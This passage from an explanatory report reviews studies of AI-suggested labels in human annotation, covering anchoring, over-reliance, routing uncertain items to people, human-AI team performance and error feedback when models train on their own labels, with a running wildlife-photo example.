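To draw up the list of topics, two experts started with 22 suggestions from GPT-4 and two started from scratch. The pair with GPT-4's list spent most of their effort merging and deleting its topics, and finished with 12. The other pair finished with 27. All four then agreed on a combined list of 20, five of which had no counterpart in GPT-4's list. One of the five, "Policing & Surveillance", took up little of the interviews, but the experts adamantly defended it. The suggestions affected the choice of categories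 before anyone had labelled a paragraph.

For the second job, each expert labelled one interview with GPT-4's suggestions and another without. All four agreed with GPT-4 more when they could see its labels. Their average agreement with it, corrected for chance, was 43.9% without suggestions and 71.5% with them. Speed rose by 133.5%, from 96 to 225 words per minute, leaving out one expert who was interrupted. One of the other three got through 330 words per minute, which is faster than most people read, so skimming may account for some of the time saved. With four people and four interviews, the size of both effects is very uncertain.

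An earlier study had more favourable results. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021), Beck, Lee and colleagues asked 21 students to decide whether tweets supported the government's Covid-19 measures, opposed them, mentioned them neutrally or were unrelated. Seven students saw no suggestions. Another seven saw suggestions from a model trained on tweets that experts had labelled. The last seven also saw suggestions from this model, but it was retrained on each student's own answers.

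On 60 tweets with expert reference labels, annotators' accuracy averaged 71% without suggestions, 91% with the fixed model and 83% with the retrained one. But those 60 tweets were among the 200 that the researchers had used to build the model. The fixed model's suggestions matched the experts' labels on 97% of them, whereas its accuracy on tweets held out of training was 68%. The 20-point gain shows how much nearly perfect suggestions can help novices. The gain on new tweets was probably much smaller, if there was one.

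The students rejected between 27% and 32% of the suggestions, and the rate hardly changed between the first round and the second. Many of their corrections were sensible. For instance, the model had labelled a tweet about the supermodel Naomi Campbell travelling in a protective suit as a comment on government measures. One student accepted almost every suggestion, spending less than a second on each tweet, and the researchers removed that student's labels. A project that doesn't record how long people spend on each item could easily keep labels like these.

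### Videos, boxes and disputed photos

Suggestions have saved time on tasks that involve a lot of manual marking. In *An Evaluation of Hybrid Annotation Workflows on High-Ambiguity Spatiotemporal Video Footage* (Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and colleagues, 2025), 18 volunteers divided videos into segments and marked each segment as normal or abnormal (showing a crime, accident or catastrophe). Each volunteer did five videos from scratch and five with a model's segments, which they could copy into their own timeline and adjust. 72% of the volunteers were faster with the suggestions, with a median saving of 35%. Across all sessions, the average time fell by 23%, from 190 seconds to 146. The advantage grew as people got used to the tool.

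*AnnoABSA* (2026) reports a similar drop in labelling time for a tool that helps people mark opinions about particular aspects of a subject. The average fell from 34.8 to 24.2 seconds per example.

Another way to use a model's output is to show people where it is likely to be wrong. In *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention*, Kassem Sbeyti, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 120 people to adjust the boxes a model had drawn around cars, cyclists and other objects in street scenes. Half saw boxes with coloured borders, from blue where the model was certain of the position to red where it was uncertain. The researchers scored each box by intersection over union, the area it shares with the reference box divided by the total area the two boxes cover.

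The model's own boxes averaged 86.9%. People who saw no colours raised this to 88.3%, and people who saw colours raised it to 89.0% while spending 7.2% less time on each image. The benefits came from the harder images, with no significant difference on easy ones. The overall time saving was only about two seconds per image and was not significant in a stricter statistical test.

Without the colours, people tended to adjust boxes that already fitted well and leave the uncertain ones alone. The colours reversed this pattern. They also led people to edit fewer of the boxes marked blue for certain, which is efficient if the model's confidence is well calibrated, but otherwise means people will skip blue boxes that are in the wrong place. Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues suggest occasionally asking annotators to review some blue boxes and tracking how often they correct them.

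Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, used model suggestions to find mistakes in existing human labels. They were relabelling part of ImageNet, a collection of photos in 1,000 categories that researchers use to compare image models. Annotators rechecked a set of photos where GPT-4o disagreed with the new labels. They saw GPT-4o's label, another model's, the original ImageNet label and their own team's label, without being told the source of each. In about half of the disputed cases with a single label, they switched to GPT-4o's label or added it to their own.

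These annotators had trained for the job and didn't know which label came from GPT-4o when they overruled their own team, which is decent evidence that the model had found real mistakes. The comparison doesn't measure GPT-4o's accuracy, because the team looked only at photos where the model disagreed with them. Choosing between the two labels at random would also favour GPT-4o half the time, so the result depends on how carefully the annotators looked.

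The same group later relabelled all 50,000 photos in ImageNet's validation set (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026, *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*). They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong. Annotators could consult anonymous model suggestions, which the researchers concede may still have nudged them towards certain labels.

### Why the results differ

Part of the explanation is how much work a suggestion replaces. It saves time if

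checking time + (share of suggestions that are wrong × correction time) < time to label from scratch.

Marking the start and end of every segment in a video takes many steps, so a decent draft saves a lot of work. In the New York study, annotators still had to read the quote and think about it, and the text suggestions added to their reading. The wildlife volunteers likewise spend most of their 20 seconds per photo looking at the animal, and choosing "polecat" from a list takes only a moment. Suggestions can save much of that time only if the volunteers look less carefully.

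A model's draft doesn't always save time, even when the manual work is slow. Starting from SAM 3's outlines saved Meta's annotators very little time on images and slowed them down on video. But suggestions can save time on a subjective task if each item needs many answers. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two annotators judged the sentiment and emotional effects of short texts, with a model's yes-or-no labels already filled in. Without those labels, they took about 50% longer and agreement was only slightly lower. The researchers then kept the model's labels on the screen for the rest of the work, though a trial with two people and 40 texts is too small to rule out anchoring.

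People also let more errors through when correcting them takes more effort. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked suggested figures for carbon dioxide emissions against tables in company reports. Those who had to correct the errors they flagged made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong suggestions. A bonus for accuracy had no consistent effect, but people sceptical of AI caught more errors. A pre-filled species label has the same weakness if a volunteer who rejects "polecat" then has to search a menu of 60 animals.

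Anyone could have checked those emission figures in the tables, so having a right answer doesn't protect people who don't look for it. But a right answer does let a determined annotator settle a dispute. One ImageNet photo was labelled "Saharan horned viper", but the snake was a sidewinder, which looks nearly identical to non-experts. The team confirmed this by tracing the photo to a wildlife biologist in Utah. No such search can settle whether a New Yorker's remark belongs under "Trust, Rapport, & Relationships", so an annotator who is unsure has little evidence to weigh against GPT-4's answer.

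Expertise only partly protects annotators from being swayed by a model's suggestions. The more experienced pathologists relied less on the AI, but the policy experts moved a long way towards GPT-4's suggestions. While drawing up their topics, the two experts who had GPT-4's list at first questioned its broad labels, then grew more comfortable with them. Both tasks call for judgement, but pathologists routinely estimate tumour cell percentages, whereas the policy experts were working with a new list of topics. People may stick to their own answers more when they have given that kind of answer many times before.

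There is less evidence about how the display of suggestions affects annotators. Schroeder and colleagues compared formats directly and found that the presence of a suggestion mattered much more than its format. Yi did not test two conflicting suggestions against a single one. The second look at ImageNet comes closest to that comparison, but it had no group that saw only GPT-4o's label. When two suggestions conflict, the annotator knows that at least one model is wrong, but may find it harder to think of a third answer when both are.

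### Fewer slips or more anchoring?

When suggestions make annotators agree more, it may be because the annotators make fewer careless mistakes. Someone who has to consider 20 themes for each of 20 quotes will overlook some. If five people overlook different themes, a reminder makes their answers more alike and more accurate. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labels what a text reveals about its writer, annotators had missed the Italian sentence "Questo non sembra vegetariano!" ("This doesn't look vegetarian!") as a sign that the writer was vegetarian, and a language model flagged it.

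Gutiérrez and colleagues conclude that the model's suggestions removed random variation in where annotators placed boundaries in videos, without distorting their judgement. Agreement between annotators rose from 0.62 without suggestions to 0.67 with them, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Agreement with the consensus of all the annotators stayed about the same, at 0.63 without suggestions and 0.64 with them. But three of the six people behind each consensus had seen the suggestions, so if the model had misled them, the consensus would have shifted too and their labels would still have matched it fairly well.

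Higher agreement is weak evidence of better labels. Beck, Eckman and colleagues point out that it can overstate quality when several annotators have seen the same suggestion. They also cite earlier research in which errors were more systematic when people corrected a model's labels than when they worked alone. A majority vote removes random errors much better than systematic ones.

A better test is to show some wrong suggestions on purpose. The wildlife group could take photos with reliable reference labels and randomly assign volunteers to see the right species, a wrong species or no suggestion. If suggestions only prevent slips, volunteers who see a wrong one should do about as well as those who see none. For the volunteer described earlier, a right suggestion raises accuracy from 90% to 95%, but a wrong one cuts it to 40%. The group would have to correct the affected labels and keep them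 out of the training set.

For subjective tasks, where there may be no reliable reference, researchers can test for anchoring by showing different groups of annotators suggestions from different models. If the suggestions only help people notice what they would otherwise have missed, those who see GPT-4's suggestions and those who see Llama's should produce much the same labels. Anchoring should instead bring each group's labels closer to those of the model it saw.

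Schroeder and colleagues' published scores are consistent both with annotators making fewer slips and with their anchoring on the model's suggestions. Each model had an F1 score of .79 against the labels of the people who saw its suggestions, and the two models scored .62 against each other. That is roughly what to expect if both models matched a single set of correct labels at .79 and made unrelated mistakes, since 0.79 × 0.79 is about 0.62. The published scores don't include a comparison between Llama's labels and those of the people who saw GPT-4's suggestions. A score near .79 would favour fewer slips, and a much lower one would point to anchoring. The researchers have released their annotations, so someone could calculate this score.

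A narrower question would also help explain why the theme went from 4 occurrences to 19. New annotators could read the additional quotes, mixed with others, and answer only whether the speaker mentions basing decisions on data. They would see no suggestions, but they would be unlikely to overlook the theme because they would be considering only one instead of 20. If most of them said yes, the original annotators had probably missed the theme in those quotes, and if most said no, GPT-4's suggestions had probably led people to apply it too broadly.

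### When disagreement is worth keeping

Even an accurate model suggestion can remove useful differences between annotators' labels. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) cites research in which judgements on subjective tasks, such as whether a text is toxic or sexist, varied with annotators' gender and race. Such tasks may have no single correct label, and the differences between groups are part of what a researcher wants to measure.

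Suppose 60% of one group of annotators and 20% of another would call a post offensive. If a model suggests "offensive" to everyone, and half of those who would have disagreed go along with it, the figures become 80% and 60%. The gap between the groups shrinks from 40 points to 20. The labels look more consistent, but they understate how differently the two groups see the post.

In the wildlife project each photo does have a right answer, but disagreement is still useful because it shows which photos need a specialist. If a volunteer accepts the model's suggestion of "polecat" but would have entered "pine marten" unaided, the disagreement is never recorded.

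Schroeder and colleagues suggest that showing the model's confidence or several alternatives might preserve more of the variation, but they didn't test either. *WhoSaidIt* held back the model's answer until the annotator had made a first judgement. An expert then reviewed the cases where the two disagreed. This keeps the first answers independent and still catches some omissions. If the software also records any changes annotators make after seeing the suggestion, the group can measure anchoring directly. But people have to label every item in full, so the method saves no time on the first answer. The expert also never sees a mistake that the annotator and the model both make.

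A compromise that takes less work is to show suggestions to only some volunteers. If three of the five people who label a photo see the suggestion "polecat" and two see no suggestion, the project gets some of the benefit of suggestions and keeps two independent votes. The project should also save the model's original output, because otherwise nobody can tell afterwards whether a person chose a label or just left the model's in place. *Evaluating the Impact of LLM-Assisted Annotation in a Perspectivized Setting* (2025) kept an untouched copy of the model's labels for Brazilian television news while five annotators edited another copy.

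## Helping people with the items the model finds hard

If the wildlife group sends volunteers only the photos the model labels with low confidence, any suggestions they see will be among the model's least accurate. But showing them nothing may withhold useful information, because the model's output can contain some even when its label is wrong. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested routing and assistance together at Google DeepMind. They were looking for complementarity, where people and a model together are more accurate than either alone.

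### The fact-checking task

Raters decided whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were factually accurate. A typical claim was that phosphorus and nitrogen act as fertilisers for algae. The 1,918 sentences came from Gemini's answers to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers rated each sentence, and their majority answer became the reference label.

The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained on human demonstrations of fact-checking. It split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out word-for-word quotes, wrote an explanation for each claim and gave a verdict. The team ran it 50 times per sentence and threw out badly formatted runs, which left about 33. The most common verdict became the AI's label, and the share of runs that agreed with it became the confidence. Because there were two possible verdicts, confidence ranged from 0.5 to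 1. It matched actual accuracy fairly well.

The human raters were crowdworkers from the recruitment site Prolific. The team selected them for general competence rather than for skill at fact-checking, but they too could search the web.

### Sending people the uncertain sentences

In the first wave, 475 people rated the sentences without help, giving about 5.5 ratings per sentence. Individual ratings were right 75.1% of the time, and the majority vote 80.6%. (The paper's appendix gives 84.7% for the majority vote.) The AI was right 87.7% of the time.

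On the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower, people did better. Their majority vote was right on 71.3% of these, and the AI on 60.5%. Converting the percentages to approximate counts shows what happens when those sentences go to people:

| | Sentences | Right with AI alone | Right with routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence above 0.62 | 1,638 | 1,513 | 1,513 |
| Confidence of 0.62 or lower | 280 | 169 | 200 |
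| All | 1,918 | 1,682 (87.7%) | 1,713 (89.3%) |

The gain equals the share of sentences that go to people multiplied by their advantage on those sentences, or 0.146 × 10.8 ≈ 1.6 points. It is statistically significant. At the $0.30 per label in the earlier routing example, 5.5 labels per sentence cost $1.65, so sending a sentence to people is worthwhile only if a mistake costs more than about $15. The $0.30 is probably too low, because people took over two minutes to check a fact.

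Routing also does not correct 125 of the AI's 236 mistakes, because the AI made them with confidence above 0.62. Even if people had labelled all 280 of their sentences correctly, overall accuracy would have reached only 93.5%.

### Nine kinds of help

For the second wave, the team split raters into ten groups averaging 72 people each. One group worked without help. Eight saw different parts of the AI's output, such as its search results, the quotes it had selected as evidence, its reasoning, its verdicts and its confidence. The last group saw a "debate" between two full outputs that argued for opposite verdicts.

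The table gives the accuracy of individual raters on the 280 low-confidence sentences for three of the groups.

| What people saw | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong | All 280 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

(The 45% follows from the other figures in its row and the AI's 60.5% accuracy.)

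Showing people search results and evidence helped them when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts roughly doubled the benefit when it was right, but made people do about 16 points worse when it was wrong. This second effect is over-reliance, where people followed the AI to wrong answers when they would have done better alone. Jain and colleagues suggest that evidence can be sound even when the AI draws the wrong conclusion from it. People who see the evidence without a verdict have to draw their own conclusion.

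The best display depends on how accurate the AI is on the items that reach people. If the rates in the table held for easier sentences, showing evidence alone would be best until the AI was right on about 74% of them. The display with verdicts would be best only between 74% and 76%, and above that the AI alone would do better than people using either display.

Some displays made little difference to accuracy. People who saw search results without selected quotes were right on 68.7% of the sentences, and those who saw the debate were right on 64.9%. Neither result was significantly different from that of people who had no help. The debate was twice as long as any other display, and the researchers think people may have ignored it. A bonus for accuracy did not reduce over-reliance on the display with reasoning and verdicts. All nine displays made people slower.

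The harm from showing reasoning and verdicts is better established than the benefit from showing evidence. The p-value was below .001 for the harm and .023 for the overall improvement with evidence, in a comparison of nine displays. If all nine were useless and the tests were independent, there would still be a 37% chance that at least one had a p-value below .05.

The team then collected more ratings with the evidence display so it could take majority votes. The majority was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, which brought accuracy on the whole set to 91.3%. But people who had taken part in the earlier experiments could join this run, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

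In the wildlife project, evidence-only assistance could mean showing volunteers an enlarged crop of the animal's throat and face next to reference photos of a marten and a polecat, without the model's guess. None of these studies tested it on photos, where the volunteer can already see the main evidence.

### What practice changed

By the third wave, many of the raters had done this task before, and some had worked on other teams' fact-checking tasks. Individuals without help were right on 74.1% of the low-confidence sentences, up from 67.3% in the second wave, so practice had raised accuracy by about as much as evidence had.

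Evidence no longer helped significantly. The fullest display, which included verdicts and confidence, now reduced individual accuracy from 74.1% to 70.0%. The next table shows accuracy on the whole set when each group's majority vote decided the labels for the 280 sentences.

| Who decided the 280 sentences | Accuracy on all 1,918 |
|---|---|
| AI | 87.7% |
| First wave, no help | 89.3% |
| Extra run in second wave, evidence | 91.3% |
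| Third wave, no help | 90.3% |
| Third wave, evidence | 90.5% |
| Third wave, evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 89.3% |
| Third wave, the same plus confidence | 88.9% |

Evidence added only 0.2 points in the third wave, where both groups came from the same practised pool, so the two-point difference between the first-wave result and 91.3% probably overstates its effect. Routing beat the AI alone in every row, even with the worst display.

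The researchers chose the threshold of 0.62 because accuracy on these same sentences was close to its highest there, which inflates the result. The third wave was only a partial check, because it collected new human ratings at that threshold but reused the sentences and the AI's verdicts. Routing might help less with a less well calibrated model. The raters were also crowdworkers. Trained fact-checkers might beat the AI on more than 280 sentences, but they might also benefit less from evidence if practice makes it redundant.

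### Teams that lose to their better member

It is unusual for people and AI together to do better than either does alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g), but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.23.

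People and AI together beat either one alone when people were the better of the two (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). In one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues cite, people classified 81% of bird photos correctly and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. On fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

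In more than 95% of the analysed systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Routing avoids this arrangement for most items. DeepMind's AI was better than people overall, which is the unfavourable case, but the team created the favourable one by having people decide only the sentences on which they were better than the AI.

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), by the same researchers, repeats the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the results. It finds that people and AI together still do worse than the better of the two alone, with a g of −0.35 across 171 comparisons. Results were better where people and AI handled different parts of a task, which fits the case for routing, although other differences between the experiments could explain it. Crowdworkers benefited less from AI than other participants did,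 so it would be a mistake to assume from DeepMind's third wave that experts have nothing to gain.

Whether a team beats its better member can also depend on the measure. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI trained a GPT-4 model called CriticGPT to point out errors in code written by ChatGPT. Experienced programmers reviewed the code either alone or starting from CriticGPT's comments, which they could delete, edit or add to. Programmers working with CriticGPT wrote more complete reviews than programmers alone, but no more complete than CriticGPT's own. Their reviews contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's, and were more complete than CriticGPT's for a given number of these errors.

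CriticGPT also found problems in existing human labels. McAleese and colleagues ran it on ChatGPT training answers that one annotator had rated "flawless". When second raters reviewed answers it had flagged, with its critiques in view, they lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. Second raters without critiques did so in only 6% of cases. The two samples differ because CriticGPT had selected the answers in the first one as suspicious, and its comments may have swayed some reviewers.

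### Tests with newer models

Two studies from 2026, both led by Jain, tried routing on a wider range of tasks, and neither repeated DeepMind's success. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, on tasks that included reading long texts, answering science questions and spotting deception. The researchers chose thresholds on 40% of the items and tested them on the rest, which removes one weakness of the DeepMind study. The best routing rule was right on 69.3% of the test items, compared with 68.9% for the AI alone and 49.9% for the human majority. The gain of 0.4 points over the AI alone is too small for the study to distinguish from chance.

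On the items with the lowest confidence, people without help were right only 28.4% of the time and the AI 37.7%. Often neither could answer these questions. At DeepMind, people had been ahead on such items. When people saw the AI's two most likely answers, their accuracy rose to 38.3%, but mainly on items the AI had right. Where the AI was wrong, the improvement was small and not significant. Xu and colleagues also found that people anchored on the first answer and discounted the second, even when the second was correct.

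Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, measured how much there was to gain. They define

opportunity = P(person right, AI wrong) and risk = P(person wrong, AI right).

Sending an item to people instead of the model raises accuracy if only the people would label it correctly, and lowers accuracy if only the model would. The probability of the first case is the opportunity, and the probability of the second is the risk. Perfect routing would send each item to whichever would label it correctly, and its gain over the more accurate of the two would equal the smaller of these probabilities. On 3,957 items, Anthropic's Sonnet model was right 65.3% of the time and a majority of three people 62.5%. The opportunity was 12.7% and the risk 15.5%, so perfect routing would have reached 78.0%.

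In practice, routing captured almost none of this. The team tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and whether people had help. Even when they chose the rule that did best on the test items for each combination, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the better single source. The model's confidence was still somewhat informative, as a correct answer from Sonnet had higher confidence than a wrong one about 73% of the time. People's agreement with each other was a weaker guide to whether they were right, at 64%.

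Help made people less useful as a check on the model. When Sonnet was wrong, unaided people were right 36.7% of the time, compared with 20.6% for those who saw three possible answers from Sonnet. Breaking the task into parts, with the answers mostly filled in by Gemini, had a similar effect. Overall human accuracy rose by two points in that case, so a group that tracked only the average would have thought the help was working. Shi and colleagues cannot show that people were randomly assigned to conditions, so some of the drop may come from differences between the groups.

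Neither study tested showing people the evidence without the AI's answer, so DeepMind's most promising display has not been properly replicated. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) comes fairly close, but the 208 crowdworkers in its fact-checking experiment always saw the AI's verdict. They named the evidence as their most useful source whether the AI was right or wrong, but used it less when the AI also gave an explanation. Debate may also be worth testing again. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it, whereas DeepMind's version didn't help.

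### As the model improves

DeepMind's AI rater is old, and a newer model would get more of those 280 sentences right. If the newer model were right on 70% of them, sending them to the unaided raters of the first wave would raise accuracy by only 0.2 points. If it were right on more than 71.3%, sending them to those raters would lower accuracy. A group that upgrades its model but keeps its old threshold could therefore end up paying for human ratings that make its labels less accurate.

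Some tasks leave hardly any room for improvement. Shi and colleagues reviewed more than 40 collections of test questions, and the most common reason for rejecting one was that a model already got nearly everything right. Their 12.7% therefore comes from tasks chosen partly because models still failed at them, and would probably be much lower on ordinary labelling work.

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, reach a similar conclusion with a mathematical model. In the model, people treat the AI's advice as separate from what they already know, even when both come from the same evidence, and so count that evidence twice. If the AI keeps improving but people get no better at using it, the AI alone eventually beats any assisted person. When people and the AI have mostly the same information, assistance is never the best option. Double counting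 could explain why DeepMind's raters did badly when they saw both the evidence and a verdict drawn from it, but not why a verdict shown with only a confidence score also misled them.

A volunteer and a model looking at the same photo have most of the same information, so the volunteer adds more if they also know that a marten has a den near that camera. People can also complement a model better than a second model does. In Shi and colleagues' data, Sonnet's mistakes overlapped more with Gemini's than with people's, and perfect routing between Sonnet and people would have been more accurate than perfect routing between the two models.

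Good models can also make people less willing to correct them. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, call this the "dominance trap", after finding in seven medical case studies that a large AI advantage could reduce the corrections people made. If a person reviews every label, the team beats the AI only when

P(AI wrong, final label right) > P(AI right, final label wrong).

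Suppose the wildlife model is right on 95% of photos and a volunteer can change any label. A volunteer who fixes every mistake can spoil about one in 19 of the correct labels before the team becomes less accurate than the model alone. If the volunteer fixes only a fifth of the mistakes, which is roughly how often Shi and colleagues' assisted raters were right when Sonnet was wrong, the limit is about one in 95.

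## What happens when a model learns from its own labels

The wildlife group also trains its next model on the labels that volunteers fix, spoil or leave alone. The current model's mistakes can therefore pass to the next one, either directly as model labels or through suggestions that volunteers accept. The second route is harder to trace if the software records accepted suggestions as human labels. A chatbot's mistakes are also harder to trace when an annotator copies its answer without telling anyone.

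### How errors build up

A made-up example shows how much the model's share of the labels can matter. Suppose that

next model's error = 0.02 + 0.9 × (average error of its training labels).

The 0.02 covers mistakes the model would make even with perfect labels. The 0.9 means that it copies nine-tenths of the errors in its labels and averages out the rest. People mislabel 5% of photos. If a share s of the labels comes from the current model, whose error is e, then

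next e = 0.02 + 0.9 × [(1 − s) × 0.05 + s × e].

After enough rounds, the error settles at (0.065 − 0.045s) ÷ (1 − 0.9s). The table starts from a model trained only on human labels, which has an error of 6.5%.

| Share of model labels | Error after ten retrainings | Long-run error | Long-run rise if 0.02 becomes 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5% | 6.5% | 1.0 point |
| Half | 7.7% | 7.7% | 1.8 points |
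| Nine-tenths | 12.1% | 12.9% | 5.3 points |
| All | 15.3% | 20.0% | 10.0 points |

Replacing the first half of the human labels lowers the score by 1.2 points, and replacing the second half lowers it by another 12.3. The last column shows that a small new fault, such as a camera with a yellowish lens, does five times as much damage when nine-tenths of the labels come from a model as when they all come from people, because most of the damage carries over from each model to the next.

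Accepted suggestions can have the same effect. Suppose that every label is decided by volunteers like the earlier one, who accepts 95% of correct suggestions and 60% of wrong ones. With two candidate species, their labels have an error of 0.05 + 0.55e, and the model's long-run error is again 12.9%. The group would record 100% of the labels as human. Without suggestions, the same volunteers would mislabel 10% of photos, and the model would settle at an error of 11%.

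The recursion leaves out a good deal, including that most groups accept only the model's confident labels. If those are wrong a quarter as often as its labels in general, the long-run error when nine-tenths of the labels come from the model is 3.1%, which is lower than with human labels alone. That is probably too optimistic, because confident labels tend to be for easy photos, from which the next model learns little. But it fits the gains from cooperative learning and from Meta's machine-checked outlines, where model labels improved the models that trained on them. Fresh photos could also lower the 0.02, because the model would see animals in new poses and light.

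The recursion's biggest omission is the difference between scattered and consistent errors. A model can average out scattered errors, but if most marten photos are labelled "polecat", the next model will probably learn the same mistake.

### Confident mistakes

Researchers call this problem confirmation bias. *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (Arazo, Ortego and colleagues, 2019) describes how training on wrong predictions makes a model more confident in them and more resistant to change. A confidence threshold then becomes less useful with each round of training, because the model's confidence in its mistakes rises above the threshold.

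Researchers tested self-training on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten categories. The model had 4,000 human labels and supplied the rest itself, updating its labels after each pass through the data. The simplest form of the method misclassified 11.40% of held-out photos. The researchers then added mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels, so that an image made of 70% cat and 30% truck gets a label in the same proportions. This makes the model less confident, and the error fell to 7.16%. On a version with 100 categories, the error fell from 48.54% to 41.80%.

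Mixup was not enough when human labels were scarce. With only 500, the error on CIFAR-10 was 32.10%. An average training batch of 100 photos contained one with a human label, so the model trained almost entirely on its own labels. Arazo and colleagues therefore put a minimum number of human-labelled photos in every batch, repeating them as necessary. This would help the wildlife group with martens only if the repeated photos included martens.

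*Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) also found that confirmation bias was worse with fewer human labels. Extra labels from another source helped more early on, when many of the model's own labels were still wrong. A group that can check only a few labels should probably do most of its checking in the first rounds.

The CIFAR tests were easier than the wildlife project. Every CIFAR category had about the same number of photos, and the training method penalised the model for putting too many in one category. In the wildlife project, where deer far outnumber martens, that penalty would push the model towards labelling as many photos "marten" as "deer".

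### How bias grows

A model can also distort its training data by making the best possible guess on each item. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) gives the example of photos of female health workers that don't show whether the woman is a doctor or a nurse. Two-thirds of the women are nurses. A model that always picks the more likely label calls them all nurses and is right 67% of the time. But if half of all new labels come from that model, the share labelled "doctor" in the dataset drifts from 33% towards 17%. If nine-tenths of new labels come from the model, the share drifts towards 3%.

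A model that instead picked "nurse" at random two-thirds of the time would preserve the proportions but be right on only 56% of the photos. A group that wants a species count could reasonably choose a different model from a group that wants the right name on each photo.

Taori and Hashimoto prove a limit on the drift. Each round adds m items with human labels and k with model labels, and the next model trains on everything so far. They choose some measure of bias, such as the share of women labelled "nurse", and let δ be the most by which a newly trained model's output can differ from its training data on that measure. The difference between the model's output and the original human labels then never exceeds

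(m + k) ÷ m × δ.

If δ is two percentage points and each round adds 500 human labels and 500 model labels, the limit on drift is four points. With 4,500 model labels per round instead of 500, the limit is 20 points. The actual drift may be much smaller.

The result is partly reassuring because even an endless loop has a limit as long as people keep adding labels. But the proof assumes that the human-labelled items are a random sample and that the model doesn't influence people's answers. Routing violates the first assumption by sending people the hard photos, and showing them the model's suggestions violates the second. If volunteers simply accept the suggestion on 400 of their 500 photos, only 100 labels are independent, and the multiplier is 50 rather than 10.

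The experiments had mixed results. Bias stayed stable in an image-classification test with uneven categories, but it grew considerably when models had to describe who was doing what in a picture, a task where they already exaggerated gender differences. In text generation, toxicity and repetition both grew, though less when the model sampled its words at random than when it searched for the most probable sequence. In the image test, retraining made the classifier both more accurate and more biased, so a group that tracked only accuracy would have missed the increase in bias.

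Developers encountered such loops before anyone proved a theorem about them. Taori and Hashimoto cite researchers at Google who began watermarking machine translations because they feared their translation model would train on its own output from the web.

### Rare species and new arrivals

Because self-training drifts towards common classes, it can leave out most photos of a rare species even when every label it adds is correct. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 photos show martens, and 10% of those pass the confidence threshold, compared with 80% of the other photos. The software then adds 20 martens and 7,840 other animals to the training set. Martens make up 2% of the photos but only 0.25% of the new labels.

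The difficulty remains even when labelling starts with a large pretrained model. In *Is conservation AI ready?*, Paez Salamanca (2026) tested GPT-5.2 on 10,000 photos of Colombian vertebrates. For species with some of the fewest photos worldwide, predicted accuracy was between 6% and 12% for most animal groups, and 41% for mammals. A team that let such a model supply the first labels would begin with the most errors on the species that have the fewest correct labels to offset them.

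The problem is worse for a species missing from the model's list. If a raccoon dog appears in a photo, the model has to divide its probabilities among the species it already has, and may give "badger" 97%. Active learning won't select the photo, routing will leave it with the model, and any volunteer who gets it will see "badger" on the screen. The volunteers who discovered the "Paired Doves" glitch in gravitational-wave data had a "None of the Above" option, which this model lacks.

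Location data can make newly arrived species harder to spot. In tests on plants in Canada, *Investigating key drivers influencing AI-based detection and identification of plants* found that giving a computer vision tool a more precise location increased its mistakes on plants not established in the area and did not improve its accuracy on established ones. Location is usually good evidence about a species, but it makes a species that has just arrived seem less likely.

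### Model collapse

The best-known warning about training models on other models' output concerns generated text and images. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, had it write replacement text, trained the next model on that text, and repeated the process. The output became steadily worse, an effect they call model collapse. Rare content disappears first, and the output of later models loses most of its variety.

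Sampling alone can cause the first stage. If a phrase makes up one in 1,000 of a model's outputs, there is a 37% chance that a sample of 1,000 won't contain it. The next model has no example of it to learn from, so the phrase is unlikely to come back. When Shumailov and colleagues kept a tenth of the original text in each round, the damage was minor.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that developers usually add generated data to their existing data rather than replacing it. For linear regression, a simple case, they proved that the error grows in proportion to the number of rounds if the data are replaced each time. If the data accumulate, the error never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.64) times the first model's error. Their experiments with models of text, images and molecules showed the same pattern.

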